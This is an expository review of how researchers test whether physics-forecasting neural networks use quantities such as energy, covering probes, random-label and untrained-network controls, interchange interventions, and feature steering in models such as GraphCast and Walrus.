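Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to minimize the squared error on states where they know φ, then score the probe on new states. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in φ that the probe accounts for.

A high R² is weak evidence that a network uses a quantity if a probe would score well on any network. For example, a pendulum with unit mass, length and gravity has energy E = ½v² − cos θ, where θ is its angle and v its angular velocity. A linear probe on the raw inputs θ and v would fail, because mirror-image swings to the left and right have the same energy. A linear probe on a layer with random weights can succeed, because each unit computes a different nonlinear function of θ and v, and a weighted sum of enough such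 functions can approximate E. Reservoir computers work on the same principle.

Untrained networks are therefore an important control. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies of language models in which even random features carried much of the information that probes are used to find. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, found the same in physics. He showed a swinging pendulum to six untrained copies of DreamerV3, a network that predicts video. He then searched their activations, without using energy labels, for a quantity that stays constant along each trajectory. The quantities he found correlated with the true energy at between 0.17 and 0.908. Four of the six exceeded 0.7, the threshold he had previously taken as a sign of learning.

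Another control is to train the probe on random labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced it for language in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They assigned random labels to words, so that a probe could learn them only by memorizing, and defined selectivity as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the random one. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity, while more flexible ones can score well by memorizing. For a pendulum, researchers can shuffle the energies among the states and refit the probe. This control is easy to pass if they score the probe on new states, because no probe can predict the shuffled energy of a state it has not seen.

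Neither control shows that the network uses the quantity. Belinkov describes an experiment in which some property had the same value in every training example, so encoding it could not help the network do its task. A probe could still learn to decode the property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which should then be tested with interventions.

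### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input but replace part of its activation with the value it takes on another input. *PLOT* (2026) gives a formal version that replaces one internal value and recomputes everything downstream of it. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the procedure is also called activation patching.

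Suppose a network takes three numbers a, b and c and outputs (a + b)c, and a probe reads a + b from one of its units. The base input 1, 2, 3 gives an output of 9. On the source input 4, 5, 6, the unit holds 4 + 5 = 9. Researchers rerun the base input with the unit set to this value. If the network uses the unit, the output becomes 9 × 3 = 27. If the output stays at 9, the network gets a + b from somewhere else, even if the probe reads it accurately from this unit.

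Real networks seldom encode a quantity in a single unit, so researchers usually swap the component of the activation along a direction, such as the one given by a probe's weights. They also need a control, usually a swap along a random direction, because almost any change to the activations has some effect.

### Four criteria and the harmonic oscillator

Probing and intervention agreed in an early study of a very simple system. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained transformers on the simple harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring. Its motion is regular, not chaotic. They wanted to know which numerical method the transformers used to get from one state to the next. Each candidate method has an intermediate, a quantity that it computes on the way and that is neither an input nor an output. They proposed four criteria for saying that a network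 uses a method:

1. The network's activations encode the intermediate.
2. Networks that encode it better also predict better.
3. The intermediate accounts for almost all the variation in some part of the activations.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

Kantamneni and colleagues call the first two correlational, the third weakly causal and the fourth strongly causal. To test the third, they fitted reverse probes, which predict the activations from the intermediate.

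They considered three methods. A linear multistep method combines rates of change from several earlier steps. A Taylor expansion adds up terms in increasing powers of the time step Δt. The matrix exponential gives the exact answer by multiplying the last state by a matrix. For an undamped oscillator with position x, velocity v and frequency ω, this amounts to

x(t + Δt) = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

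v(t + Δt) = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt).

The intermediate is the matrix of the four coefficients, which the network has to infer from earlier points because ω and Δt differ between recordings. Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers of different sizes on 5,000 recordings of 65 steps each. The table gives their summary scores, and its last row shows the share of the 25 networks that still predicted better than a simple guess after the researchers replaced a hidden state with one computed from the intermediate alone.

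| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential | Matrix exponential, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the intermediate (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Variation in activations explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Successful interventions | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 | none given |

The matrix exponential did best on every criterion, and interventions based on it produced errors about ten times smaller than those based on the other methods. When the researchers computed the intermediate for a different Δt and inserted the resulting hidden state, the predictions suited the new Δt. They conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, though other methods may operate alongside it.

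One such method was not among their candidates. The positions of an undamped oscillator also obey

x(t + Δt) = 2x(t) cos(ωΔt) − x(t − Δt),

which is exact and needs only one coefficient, twice an entry of the matrix. A network that used this rule would encode part of the matrix exponential and would respond to changes in it. So the interventions are good evidence that the network uses something like cos(ωΔt), but weaker evidence about what it does with it.

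The scores were much lower for oscillators with friction. But transformers trained on damped oscillators that swing back and forth also forecast heavily damped ones, which return to rest without swinging. The networks had evidently learned something general that the probes for these three methods mostly missed. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may use a method other than these three, or that decaying motion may require less precision. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) has since applied interpretability methods to single-layer transformers on linear and nonlinear systems.

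### Liao and Cao's test of conserved quantities

In *The Objective Decides*, a July 2026 study of conserved quantities, Liao and Cao found that probing and intervention gave conflicting results. They trained a small fully connected network to predict the next state of a single pendulum, whose motion is regular, from its angle and velocity. A linear probe read the energy from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00.

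They then took the direction of the probe's weights, u = w/|w|, and many pairs of states, a target s and a donor s′. For each pair they ran the network on the target but gave its activation the donor's component along u:

h(s→s′) = h(s) + u [u·h(s′) − u·h(s)].

The rest of the network then completed its one-step prediction. Let Δg be the resulting change in some number g read from the output, and Δφ the donor's energy minus the target's. The transfer correlation is the correlation between the two over all the pairs,

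τ = corr(Δg, Δφ).

τ is close to 1 if the output follows the donor's energy and close to 0 if the swap makes no systematic difference. As controls, Liao and Cao repeated the test with a random direction and with a probe fitted to shuffled energies.

For the network's own prediction of the next state, τ was −0.01. They then trained a small additional network, or head, on the same frozen activations to output the largest angle of the swing, which depends only on the energy. For this head, the same swap gave τ = 0.97. They describe the energy as present but not used in the first case and as used in the second, and argue that the training objective, not the representation, determines whether a network uses a conserved quantity.

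They repeated the procedure on other systems and with two networks that take a stretch of history as input, a transformer and a GRU (a type of recurrent network).

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Pendulum, GRU | energy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Pendulum, transformer | energy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
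| Electrical circuit (coil and capacitor) | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Body under a central force | angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Kepler orbit | energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Wave on a 32-point grid | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Poseidon-B, fluid flow | kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

For total momentum, by contrast, the next-state τ was −0.71 for waves and also strongly negative for two bodies joined by a spring. Liao and Cao attribute this to the quantity's algebraic relation to the output. The network outputs velocities, and with unit masses the total momentum is their sum. The direction that encodes the momentum therefore overlaps with the directions that determine the output, so a swap changes the prediction whether or not the network uses the momentum. Energy depends on the squares of the velocities, so it has no such overlap. To test this explanation,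 they kept the two-body system and trained a head to output asinh(P), a nonlinear function of the momentum P. The swap then gave τ = 0.60.

Poseidon-B is a pretrained network with 158 million parameters that forecasts solutions of partial differential equations. Liao and Cao ran it on 512 fluid trajectories. The table's result for kinetic energy comes from the network's bottleneck, its most compressed layer. Swapping a sum of velocities over the whole flow had equally little effect there. In a layer close to the output, swapping that sum did change the prediction (τ = 0.36), but swapping the kinetic energy still did not. This fits the rule only with an added condition, that the layer is close enough to the output for the simple algebraic relation to still hold after the layers in between.

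### Why a correct simulator need not use energy

The calculation that a next-state predictor has to reproduce can be done by hand. For a unit pendulum at θ = 1 radian and v = 0.5, with a time step of 0.02, the acceleration is −sin θ = −0.8415. The new velocity is therefore 0.5 − 0.02 × 0.8415 = 0.4832, and the new angle is 1 + 0.02 × 0.4832 = 1.0097. The step uses the angle and the velocity but doesn't compute the energy, even though it nearly conserves it, with a value of −0.4153 before the step and −0.4154 after.

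The simulator that produced Bao's pendulum videos works this way. Its stepping rule does not exactly conserve the textbook energy or any quantity that appears in its code, but it nearly conserves a slightly different "shadow" energy. Over his trajectories, the textbook energy oscillated by about 12% without drifting.

Suppose the simulator also calculated the energy at each step and stored it in a variable that no other part of the program used. A probe would recover the energy perfectly from the program's memory, but overwriting the variable would never change a forecast. The energy would be inert by Liao and Cao's test, even though the simulator's physics would be complete.

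A different program could be just as accurate and depend on the energy at every step. It would store the angle, the energy and the direction of motion, and recover the velocity from

v = ±√(2(E + cos θ)).

With E = −0.4153 and θ = 1, this gives the correct value of 0.5. The program would need to handle the turning points, where the direction changes, but otherwise its forecasts would match the first program's. Replacing E with a donor's energy would change those forecasts. An interchange intervention could therefore distinguish the two programs, but the difference would not be evidence that either had the wrong physics, since both have the right physics.

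Even a Hamiltonian network, which conserves energy by design, computes its forecast from the slopes of its learned energy function H, not from the value of H. Adding 100 to H everywhere would change neither the slopes nor the forecast.

Liao and Cao accept much of this. They note that the full state already determines the next one, so conserved quantities are redundant and a good predictor should store the state instead. Their result is a sound warning against assuming that a network uses a quantity because a probe can decode it, but it gives no reason to think that the pendulum network has missed the physics.

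### Doubts about the two values of τ

The high τ for the trained head is close to a foregone conclusion. Suppose that the head is simply the probe itself, w·h + b. The swap changes its output by

w·u [u·h(s′) − u·h(s)] = w·h(s′) − w·h(s),

because w·u is the length of w. The right-hand side is the probe's own estimate of the difference in energy. If the probe is accurate, τ is 1 whatever network it reads from, trained or untrained. The actual heads were small networks and not identical to the probe, but anything that learns to output the energy from activations must depend on some part of them that encodes the energy. The result describes the head. The original network's forecasts are exactly what they were before anyone attached it.

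The same applies to the asinh test. A head trained to output asinh(P) has to depend on P, because asinh(P) rises whenever P rises, although Liao and Cao present the test as changing only the algebra of the output.

A less obvious problem is that τ can be near zero for the next state even when the energy affects the prediction. Liao and Cao take g to be one coordinate of the predicted state, which for a pendulum is the angle or the velocity. If the donor's activation replaced the entire original activation, the network would predict the donor's next state, including its energy. But a swinging pendulum moves left as often as right at any given energy, so the change in velocity would have no overall correlation with the change in energy, and τ would be about 0. The energy of the predicted state, ½v² − cos θ, would be a better choice of g, because the same replacement would then give a τ near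 1.

This also casts doubt on the algebraic rule. Liao and Cao predict that a conserved quantity will be inert when it has no linear relation to the outputs over the states tested. But its correlation with any single output will then tend to vanish whether or not the network uses the quantity. The rule may therefore describe when correlations vanish more than when networks leave a quantity unused. The pendulum network probably doesn't use the energy, since the task doesn't require it, but a τ of −0.01 is little further evidence of this.

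Swapping only the energy also leaves no correct prediction to compare the network's output with. A pendulum's angle and velocity determine its energy, so an activation that combines the target's angle and velocity with the donor's energy doesn't correspond to any physical state.

Some of the reported numbers don't fit together:

- For momentum in the spring system, Liao and Cao give τ as −1.02 in one place and −0.69 in another. A correlation can't be lower than −1.
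- The R² of 0.99 for the wave comes from a network trained to output the energy. In the network trained to predict the next state, the probe reached only 0.13, so the wave is not a case of a quantity that is easy to decode but unused.
- In a more conservative version of the test, the τ of the pendulum's head fell from 0.97 to 0.17, although it remained clearly above zero.

The systems are also less varied than they look. Liao and Cao's body under a central force obeys the same inverse-square law as their Kepler orbit, so the two are the same system with a different choice of states. The motion of two bodies that attract each other is regular, although Liao and Cao describe the Kepler orbit as chaotic. The pendulum, the circuit, the spring and the wave are regular too. Only the fluid flows might be chaotic, and Liao and Cao report no Lyapunov exponents for them.

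### Twelve models and a shortcut

Liao and Cao also claim that their measure predicts how well a network will do outside its training data. They define the deployment gap as the τ for a readout that needs the quantity minus the τ for the network's own prediction. They trained twelve models on an artificial task that could be solved either with a conserved quantity or with a shortcut that worked only on the training data. A probe decoded the quantity with an R² of 1.00 in all twelve. The six models that relied on the shortcut had a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14 on out-of-distribution data, while the other six had a gap of about 0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. The correlation between gap and accuracy across all twelve was 0.97.

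With two tight clusters, a correlation this high says little about the relation within either one. Suppose that the accuracy was the same for all the models in a cluster and that the gap varied within it at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The clusters are 0.79 apart, so the correlation would still be

r = 0.395/√(0.395² + 0.1²) = 0.97.

The separation is unlikely to be luck, since a random ranking would put six given models above the other six only once in 924 times. So the gap can distinguish models that rely on a shortcut from models that don't, in a task designed to produce both. The experiment doesn't show that the gap can rank ordinary forecasting networks, which may all mix good and bad rules to different degrees.

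The paper also seems inconsistent about what a large gap means. In their advice to other researchers, Liao and Cao interpret it as a sign that a network represents a quantity without using it, as the pendulum network does. But in the twelve-model test, the models with a large gap are the ones that use the quantity.

### Edits that miss copies or take the wrong route

A network can hold the same quantity in several places, so deleting one direction may not remove it, as Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose a layer has two units that both hold y, so that h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read y from the second unit. If the rest of the network also reads y from the second unit, its performance won't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it didn't use y.

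Jiang deleted a probe's direction from small networks trained to track such things as the depth of nested brackets. In every case he checked, a newly fitted probe matched the original probe's accuracy. He then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% relative to the starting level, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In one of these models, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy by 0.02%.

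Liao and Cao acknowledge the problem and treat their high values of τ as lower bounds. In networks of different widths, the τ of the pendulum's head rose to 0.70 at 16 units and fell to 0.19 at 64, although the probe's R² stayed at 0.98. They attribute the fall to extra copies. But copies can also hide a real dependence, which makes their low values harder to interpret. They repeated the next-state test on the pendulum with swaps of 5 and 16 dimensions and found no more effect than from random swaps. This would be a good answer to Jiang, except that the choice of output coordinate could have hidden an effect in those tests too.

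*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside physics. Probes could decode many task variables from a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but deleting the directions the probes used had about as little effect as deleting random ones, and much less than intervening on the whole internal state. Jiang's explanation may apply here too.

Wider deletions are harder to interpret in physics than in Jiang's tasks because energy is a function of the angles and velocities. Removing every linear trace of energy may damage the network's encoding of those variables, which would make the forecasts worse even if the network didn't use the energy.

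Interventions can also wrongly suggest that a network uses a feature. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that an edit can change the output as if a feature had changed, while working through a normally dormant pathway.

### From one step to a rollout

Liao and Cao deliberately tested a single step, to keep the direct effect of a swap separate from errors that build up later. But a conserved quantity matters most over many steps. Bao therefore tested rollouts, again on a single pendulum. He trained three DreamerV3 networks on video only and looked for a function C of the activations with the lowest ratio of

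(mean variance of C within a trajectory) / (total variance of C).

The ratio is 0 for a quantity that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. In all three trained networks, the search found a quantity whose correlation with energy was between 0.967 and 0.975, compared with 0.17 to 0.908 in the untrained ones. The same search found nothing comparable in networks trained on a pendulum with friction, which conserves no such quantity, so the search does not find a conserved quantity in every network.

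C stayed almost constant while the trained networks received real video frames, but it drifted in rollouts. Bao then corrected the activations at every step to move C back towards its starting value, which reduced the error over 50 steps by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. Holding random quantities constant instead usually made the forecasts much worse, with a median increase in error of 54%. But in one network, 3 of the 20 random quantities reduced the error more than C did, the best of them by 21.9%. Bao also fitted C on the same trajectories he used to measure the improvement.

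The correction shows that drift in an energy-like quantity contributes to the error, but not that the networks use that quantity. The same correction could improve a crude simulator whose energy drifts, even if the simulator itself never computes energy.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, edited a quantity that is required to predict the next step. They trained a recurrent network on two discs that move and collide in a box, then changed its 192-number internal state once to alter one disc's velocity. A simulator started from the same positions with the new velocity can provide the correct outcome for comparison. Changing the state along only four directions was enough to put the network on the new course for 12 steps, with no further input. The result met a standard that Liu and Chen had set in advance,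 success in at least two out of three newly trained networks.

Edits to a disc's position failed their controls. Predicting a collision requires knowing where the discs are, so a quantity that a network must use can evidently fail this kind of test. *Compact but Moving* (2026), a sequel on the same two-disc system, examines how the effect of a velocity edit spreads through the rest of the network's internal state as the rollout continues.

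### A test on a chaotic double pendulum

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published reply to Liao and Cao, no independent replication, and no comparable test on a chaotic double pendulum. Such a test is feasible. The frictionless double pendulum has a known energy, and its chaotic motion conserves little else, so researchers would be less likely to mistake another conserved quantity for the energy. They would need to choose starting states that produce chaotic motion. *Deep learning of dynamics and signal-noise decomposition with time-stepping constraints* (2018) used a double pendulum to demonstrate a method for learning equations of motion, but at a low energy where the motion isn't chaotic.

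The test could go as follows:

1. Simulate a pendulum with unit masses and lengths at 25 to 100 joules above rest, where Cabrera and colleagues found that almost every start leads to chaos. Use an integrator that keeps the energy from drifting. Train several networks to predict the next state, and train others at one or two joules for comparison.
2. Fit probes for the energy, the angles and the velocities, and compare them with probes on untrained networks.
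3. Swap a quantity that the equations need, such as one rod's velocity, and compare the prediction with a simulation from the altered state. If this swap fails, a failed swap of energy means nothing.
4. Swap the energy, using a subspace of several directions instead of one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes how to learn such a subspace for a language model by searching for the directions whose swaps best produce the predicted outputs. Random subspaces of the same size serve as controls, and a refitted probe shows whether copies of the energy remain.
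5. Score each swap by the energy of the predicted state.

For the fourth step, researchers have to decide how a change in energy should alter the state, since many states share the same energy. One choice is to keep both angles and multiply both velocities by the same factor. If the target has 20 joules of kinetic energy and the donor's total energy is 25 joules higher, the factor is 1.5, because 20 × 1.5² = 45. The simulator can then compute the correct next state. Researchers should also use the refitted probes to confirm that the angles can still be decoded after the swap.

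Chaos makes the positions in long rollouts harder to compare, because even a tiny random edit soon puts the pendulum in the wrong place. But if an edit has given the network's pendulum the donor's energy, and the network conserves energy well, the rollout should stay near that energy long after its positions have become unpredictable.

A network that receives all four numbers of the state, free of noise, would probably show no use of energy here either, for the same reason as with the single pendulum. Training networks on noisy recordings would be more informative. Because the energy is constant, a network with a long context could average many rough estimates of it and use the average to correct its estimate of the current velocities. If the errors were independent, the average of 100 estimates would be ten times as accurate as a single estimate. The GRU and the transformer in Liao and Cao's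 study received a stretch of history, but their data were noise-free, so averaging would have helped little. If networks began to respond to swaps of energy as the noise increased, that would be much better evidence that they use energy than a head trained to output it.

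## What analysis of the internals of forecasting networks has found

Probes and interchange interventions test for a quantity that researchers chose in advance, such as energy. In other studies, researchers start from the network and try to work out what its parts compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that names the internal variables behind a behavior and the causal paths connecting them, predicts what the network will do on new inputs, and can be tested by intervening. Work on forecasting networks comes close to this standard only for very small networks. In large networks, researchers have found individual features that resemble physical phenomena, and in a few cases they have shown that changing one changes the forecast.

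### The Lorenz system in four units

Li and Ravela (2019), in *Neural Networks as Geometric Chaotic Maps*, looked for the smallest network that could imitate the Lorenz system. Theirs has one hidden layer:

x(n + 1) = W₂ tanh(W₁x(n) + b₁) + b₂.

Here x(n) is the three-number state at step n, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are vectors, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to between −1 and 1. A network with four hidden units, and so 31 adjustable numbers, traced the butterfly-shaped attractor after training on only 40 pairs of successive states, 0.01 time units apart. Over 5 and 50 steps, nearby trajectories separated at almost the same rates in the network as in the true system. Over 500 steps, the rates approached the true largest Lyapunov exponent, about 0.91. A five-unit network trained on 100 states with x above −5 also traced the part of the attractor missing from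 its training data, about a quarter of the whole.

To explain how such a network becomes chaotic, Li and Ravela follow the vector y of hidden-unit outputs from step to step. Substituting one step into the next gives

y(n + 1) = tanh(W\*y(n) + b\*), with W\* = W₁W₂ and b\* = W₁b₂ + b₁.

Multiplying by any square matrix is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch or shrinkage along perpendicular axes, and a second rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). Each step of the network therefore rotates, stretches and again rotates the state. The tanh function then compresses it, since the slope of tanh is never more than 1. Chaos needs stretching to separate nearby states and compression to keep the motion bounded. In the four-unit network, the stretch factors were 2.80, 1.21, 0.64 and 0, so the matrix expands two directions.

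This description is exact, but it fits every network of the same form, chaotic or not. The one-unit network y(n + 1) = tanh(2y(n)) also stretches and then compresses, yet it settles at 0.96 or −0.96 from almost any starting value. The stretch factors also don't measure the strength of the chaos. Errors on the Lorenz attractor grow by an average of 0.9% per step, so the compression and rotations must cancel nearly all of the 2.80-fold stretch. Li and Ravela derived these operations from the trained weights and did not test them by changing the weights.

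The equations themselves suggest a simpler reason why four units are enough. The only nonlinear terms in the Lorenz equations are the products xz and xy, and a product is a difference of two squares:

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²].

The network's input weights are small, at most 0.014, so on the attractor the units stay where tanh is gently curved and close to a quadratic. A network needs about four such units to compute two products. This would also explain why the five-unit network worked beyond its training data, since a quadratic law fitted to most of the attractor holds on the rest. It would also explain why networks this small failed with units that set negative values to zero, because those units have no curvature. DynaMix produces chaos with piecewise linear units, which is evidence against Li and Ravela's alternative explanation that piecewise linear functions may be unable to produce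 the flow that chaos requires.

If the simpler explanation is right, the four-unit network contains a close approximation to the Lorenz equations, and it can be this small because those equations are simple. One could test this by expanding the trained network in powers of x, y and z and comparing the coefficients with those in the Lorenz equations.

### A classifier that looks for repetition

Corbetta and de Jong (2023), in *How neural networks learn to classify chaotic time series*, studied networks that label a time series as regular or chaotic rather than forecast it. This task was set in *Classification of chaotic time series with deep learning* (2019). The networks take 500 successive values from a system as input. The training series came from the logistic map, x(n + 1) = μx(n)(1 − x(n)), which is regular or chaotic depending on μ.

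When tested on another one-variable system, the sine-circle map, these networks correctly labeled 88% of the chaotic series and 93% of the periodic ones, but only 4.5% of the regular series that never exactly repeat. They had apparently learned to detect repetition, which was almost equivalent to the absence of chaos in the training data. A network trained on non-repeating series from the sine-circle map separated regular from chaotic ones almost without error, so networks of this design can learn the distinction.

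Corbetta and de Jong then examined the activations. The first layers of these networks slide filters along the series. If the input repeats every k steps, a filter's output does too. A filter that moves two steps at a time halves an even period, so 6 becomes 3, and leaves an odd one unchanged. They used this rule to work out which period an untrained network's activations should have for each input period.

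Of 250 trained networks, 32% kept exactly the untrained pattern, and more than half of those had an accuracy of only 55% to 60%. Among the networks whose pattern changed, the middle half scored between 94% and 98%. This is a correlation, and failed training may be the cause of the unchanged pattern, because a network whose training stalls early will still resemble an untrained one.

### Delay embedding by attention

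A forecaster often receives only some of a system's variables. One value of x from the Lorenz system does not determine the next, because y and z are missing, but earlier values of x can replace them. The first two Lorenz equations can be rearranged to give

y = x + x′/σ and z = ρ − (y + y′)/x,

the second whenever x is not zero. A few recent values of x are enough to estimate the rates of change, and so to recover both hidden variables.

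Under mild conditions, Takens' theorem guarantees that each state on an attractor corresponds to a different list of delayed measurements x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ) and so on, where τ is a fixed delay. A list with more than twice as many entries as the attractor has dimensions is always long enough for this. Replacing the full state with such a list is called delay embedding.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Gregory Duthé and colleagues studied transformers with a single layer and a single attention head, meaning one set of attention weights. The layer adds the head's weighted sum of the context to the encoding of the latest value, and a small fully connected network turns the result into a forecast. They conclude that when some variables are hidden, attention acts as an adaptive delay embedding, provided the context is long enough and the internal vector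 has enough dimensions.

An average of past positions can supply a hidden velocity. Suppose the last two positions are 0.9 and 1.0 and attention weights them equally. The layer then holds their average, 0.95, and the latest position, 1.0. Subtracting the average from the latest position and doubling the result gives 0.1, the distance moved in one step. The fully connected network can do this calculation.

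The test systems included the Van der Pol oscillator, which settles into a cycle, and a reaction-diffusion equation that settles to steady states, so neither is chaotic.

### The softmax limit

The subtraction matters because attention alone can't perform it. A function called softmax produces the attention weights, and it makes them non-negative with a sum of one. The earlier rule for an undamped oscillator, with ω now standing for the angle covered in one step, is

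x(t + 1) = 2cos(ω)x(t) − x(t − 1).

If ω is 30 degrees, the coefficients are 1.732 and −1. Leaving aside any terms that encode position, an attention layer with one head and no fully connected network outputs

c[a₀x(t) + a₁x(t − 1) + …],

where the a's are the attention weights and c is a single number fixed in training. All the coefficients have the same sign, so the layer cannot represent this rule.

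Letting the weights vary from step to step does not help if the context has only two values. After −0.5 and 0, the oscillator's next value is 0.5. Any weighted average of −0.5 and 0 lies between them, so c must be negative to produce 0.5. After 0.866 and 1, the next value is 0.866, so c must be positive. The same c cannot fit both cases. According to Duthé and colleagues, layers with this restriction smooth the motion too much when the true rule needs coefficients of both signs.

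A layer with a longer context could avoid the limit. This oscillator repeats every 12 steps, so the layer could put all its weight on the value 12 steps before the one it is predicting and copy it, as context parroting does. A second head also removes the limit, because each head has its own c and one can supply the negative term. The limit is a mathematical result about a minimal layer, so it does not apply to networks as large as Chronos or Panda and can't explain Panda's attention patterns.

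### GraphCast's features

Individual units in a large network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. For an activation vector v, it finds

v ≈ Wα + b,

where the columns of W are the features, b is a constant vector, and α contains the strength of each feature, with all but a few entries equal to zero. Training requires no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

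In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) applied this method to GraphCast, a DeepMind network that forecasts global weather. GraphCast represents the atmosphere with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on the globe and updates them in 16 layers. The autoencoder they studied most closely takes its input from the eighth layer and has 4,096 features, at most 32 of which can be active at any one point on the globe.

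Some features followed the time of day or the season, and others marked the tropical rain belt, rain forests or hot deserts. Two rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast neither receives nor predicts any ice variable. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from other variables, but note that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice has a strong yearly cycle, so any feature with the right seasonal timing would track it. A stricter test would remove the average seasonal cycle from both the features and the ice before comparing them.

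As a control, which probes also need, they trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly cycles, so those cycles are not evidence of learning. But its most active features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those from the trained GraphCast corresponded more closely to weather patterns. Some features from the trained GraphCast had no physical meaning and followed the layout of the model's internal mesh.

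The best evidence concerns tropical cyclones, for which labeled maps exist. A detector based on one autoencoder feature reached an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single network unit scored 0.01. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cyclone points found, and its maximum is 1. A score of 0.48 is better than it may seem, because points without a cyclone outnumber points with one by about 10,000 to one. The autoencoder helped less with atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air, because one network unit already scored 0.30. It found no good feature for atmospheric blocking, in which a weather pattern stalls.

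MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the cyclone feature during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. At every six-hour step, they multiplied the feature's strength by a constant between 0.5 and 1.5 and left everything else in that layer unchanged. Larger factors gave stronger winds and lower pressure, and smaller factors gave a weaker storm. The storm kept roughly its normal path and died out over land, except at a factor of 1.5, where it grew without limit. Other cyclones responded similarly.

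They also checked the altered storms against the laws of physics. Around the eye of a cyclone, the pressure gradient approximately balances the other forces on the air:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the wind around it, g is gravity, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometers from the eye, increasing a wind of 50 meters per second by 10% requires a pressure gradient about 20% steeper. For moderate changes to the feature, GraphCast's wind and pressure stayed close to this balance.

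This is causal evidence that the feature affects the predicted strength of a storm, but it doesn't settle what the feature represents. MacMillan and Ouellette had wondered whether it might only detect strong rotation. If so, increasing it would still make the network predict a stronger storm. They also acknowledge that the balance may come from later layers correcting the edit. They don't report the effect of scaling other features by the same amounts, which would show how specific this effect is.

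### Steering simulated flows

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, changed the behavior of a physics network without using an autoencoder. The network, Walrus, is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on simulations of fluids and many other continuous systems. They averaged its activations over two sets of shear flows, in which neighboring layers of fluid slide past each other. One set had vortices and the other was smooth. They then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the activations in the last of Walrus's 40 blocks throughout a rollout.

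Subtracting this direction removed vortices, and adding it produced vortices in a smooth flow. The second result is stronger evidence because Walrus predicts the change from one state to the next, so an edit that suppressed all change would keep a smooth flow smooth but couldn't create a vortex. Similar directions blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids and made vortices form earlier or later. Some directions also worked in other systems. The speed direction made shock waves in a gas move faster, and the vortex direction turned moving spots in a simulated chemical reaction into spirals, although that system contains no flowing fluid.

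Fear and colleagues leave open whether the steered network simulates a consistent altered physics or only changes how the output looks. Their main experiments on shear flow used a direction that also specified where in the flow to make each change, so some of its effect may have come from inserting an average picture of a vortex. When they averaged out the positions, the vortex was smaller and less well formed even with a much stronger edit. With positions included, subtracting the direction inverted the pressure pattern, whereas weaker vortices should have flattened it. They judged the results from plots, but measuring how well the steered flows satisfy the equations of motion would give a clearer answer.

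*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a related study of a video network, shows changes only in the network's internal representations, which it does not yet decode into video.

Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, tried to correct the timing of a forecast. Their network predicts the flow behind a cylinder after the vortices have settled into a regular rhythm, so the motion is periodic, not chaotic. Such a forecast may have the right vortices at the wrong times. To shift the timing, they found pairs of features that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. Replacing a pair a, b with

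a cos φ − b sin φ and a sin φ + b cos φ

turns cos θ and sin θ into cos(θ + φ) and sin(θ + φ), which moves the oscillation forward by φ without changing its size.

The target was the network's own forecast, shifted by eight frames (about a third of a cycle). The table shows how much each edit reduced the mean squared error in the velocity along the flow. A negative number means the error grew.

| Edit | Reduction in error |
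|---|---|
| Rotating pairs of autoencoder features | 26.1% |
| Rotating pairs of principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotating pairs of raw activations | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to autoencoder features | 0.0% |
| Multiplying autoencoder features by a constant | −118.6% |
| Fixing autoencoder features at a constant | −494.1% |

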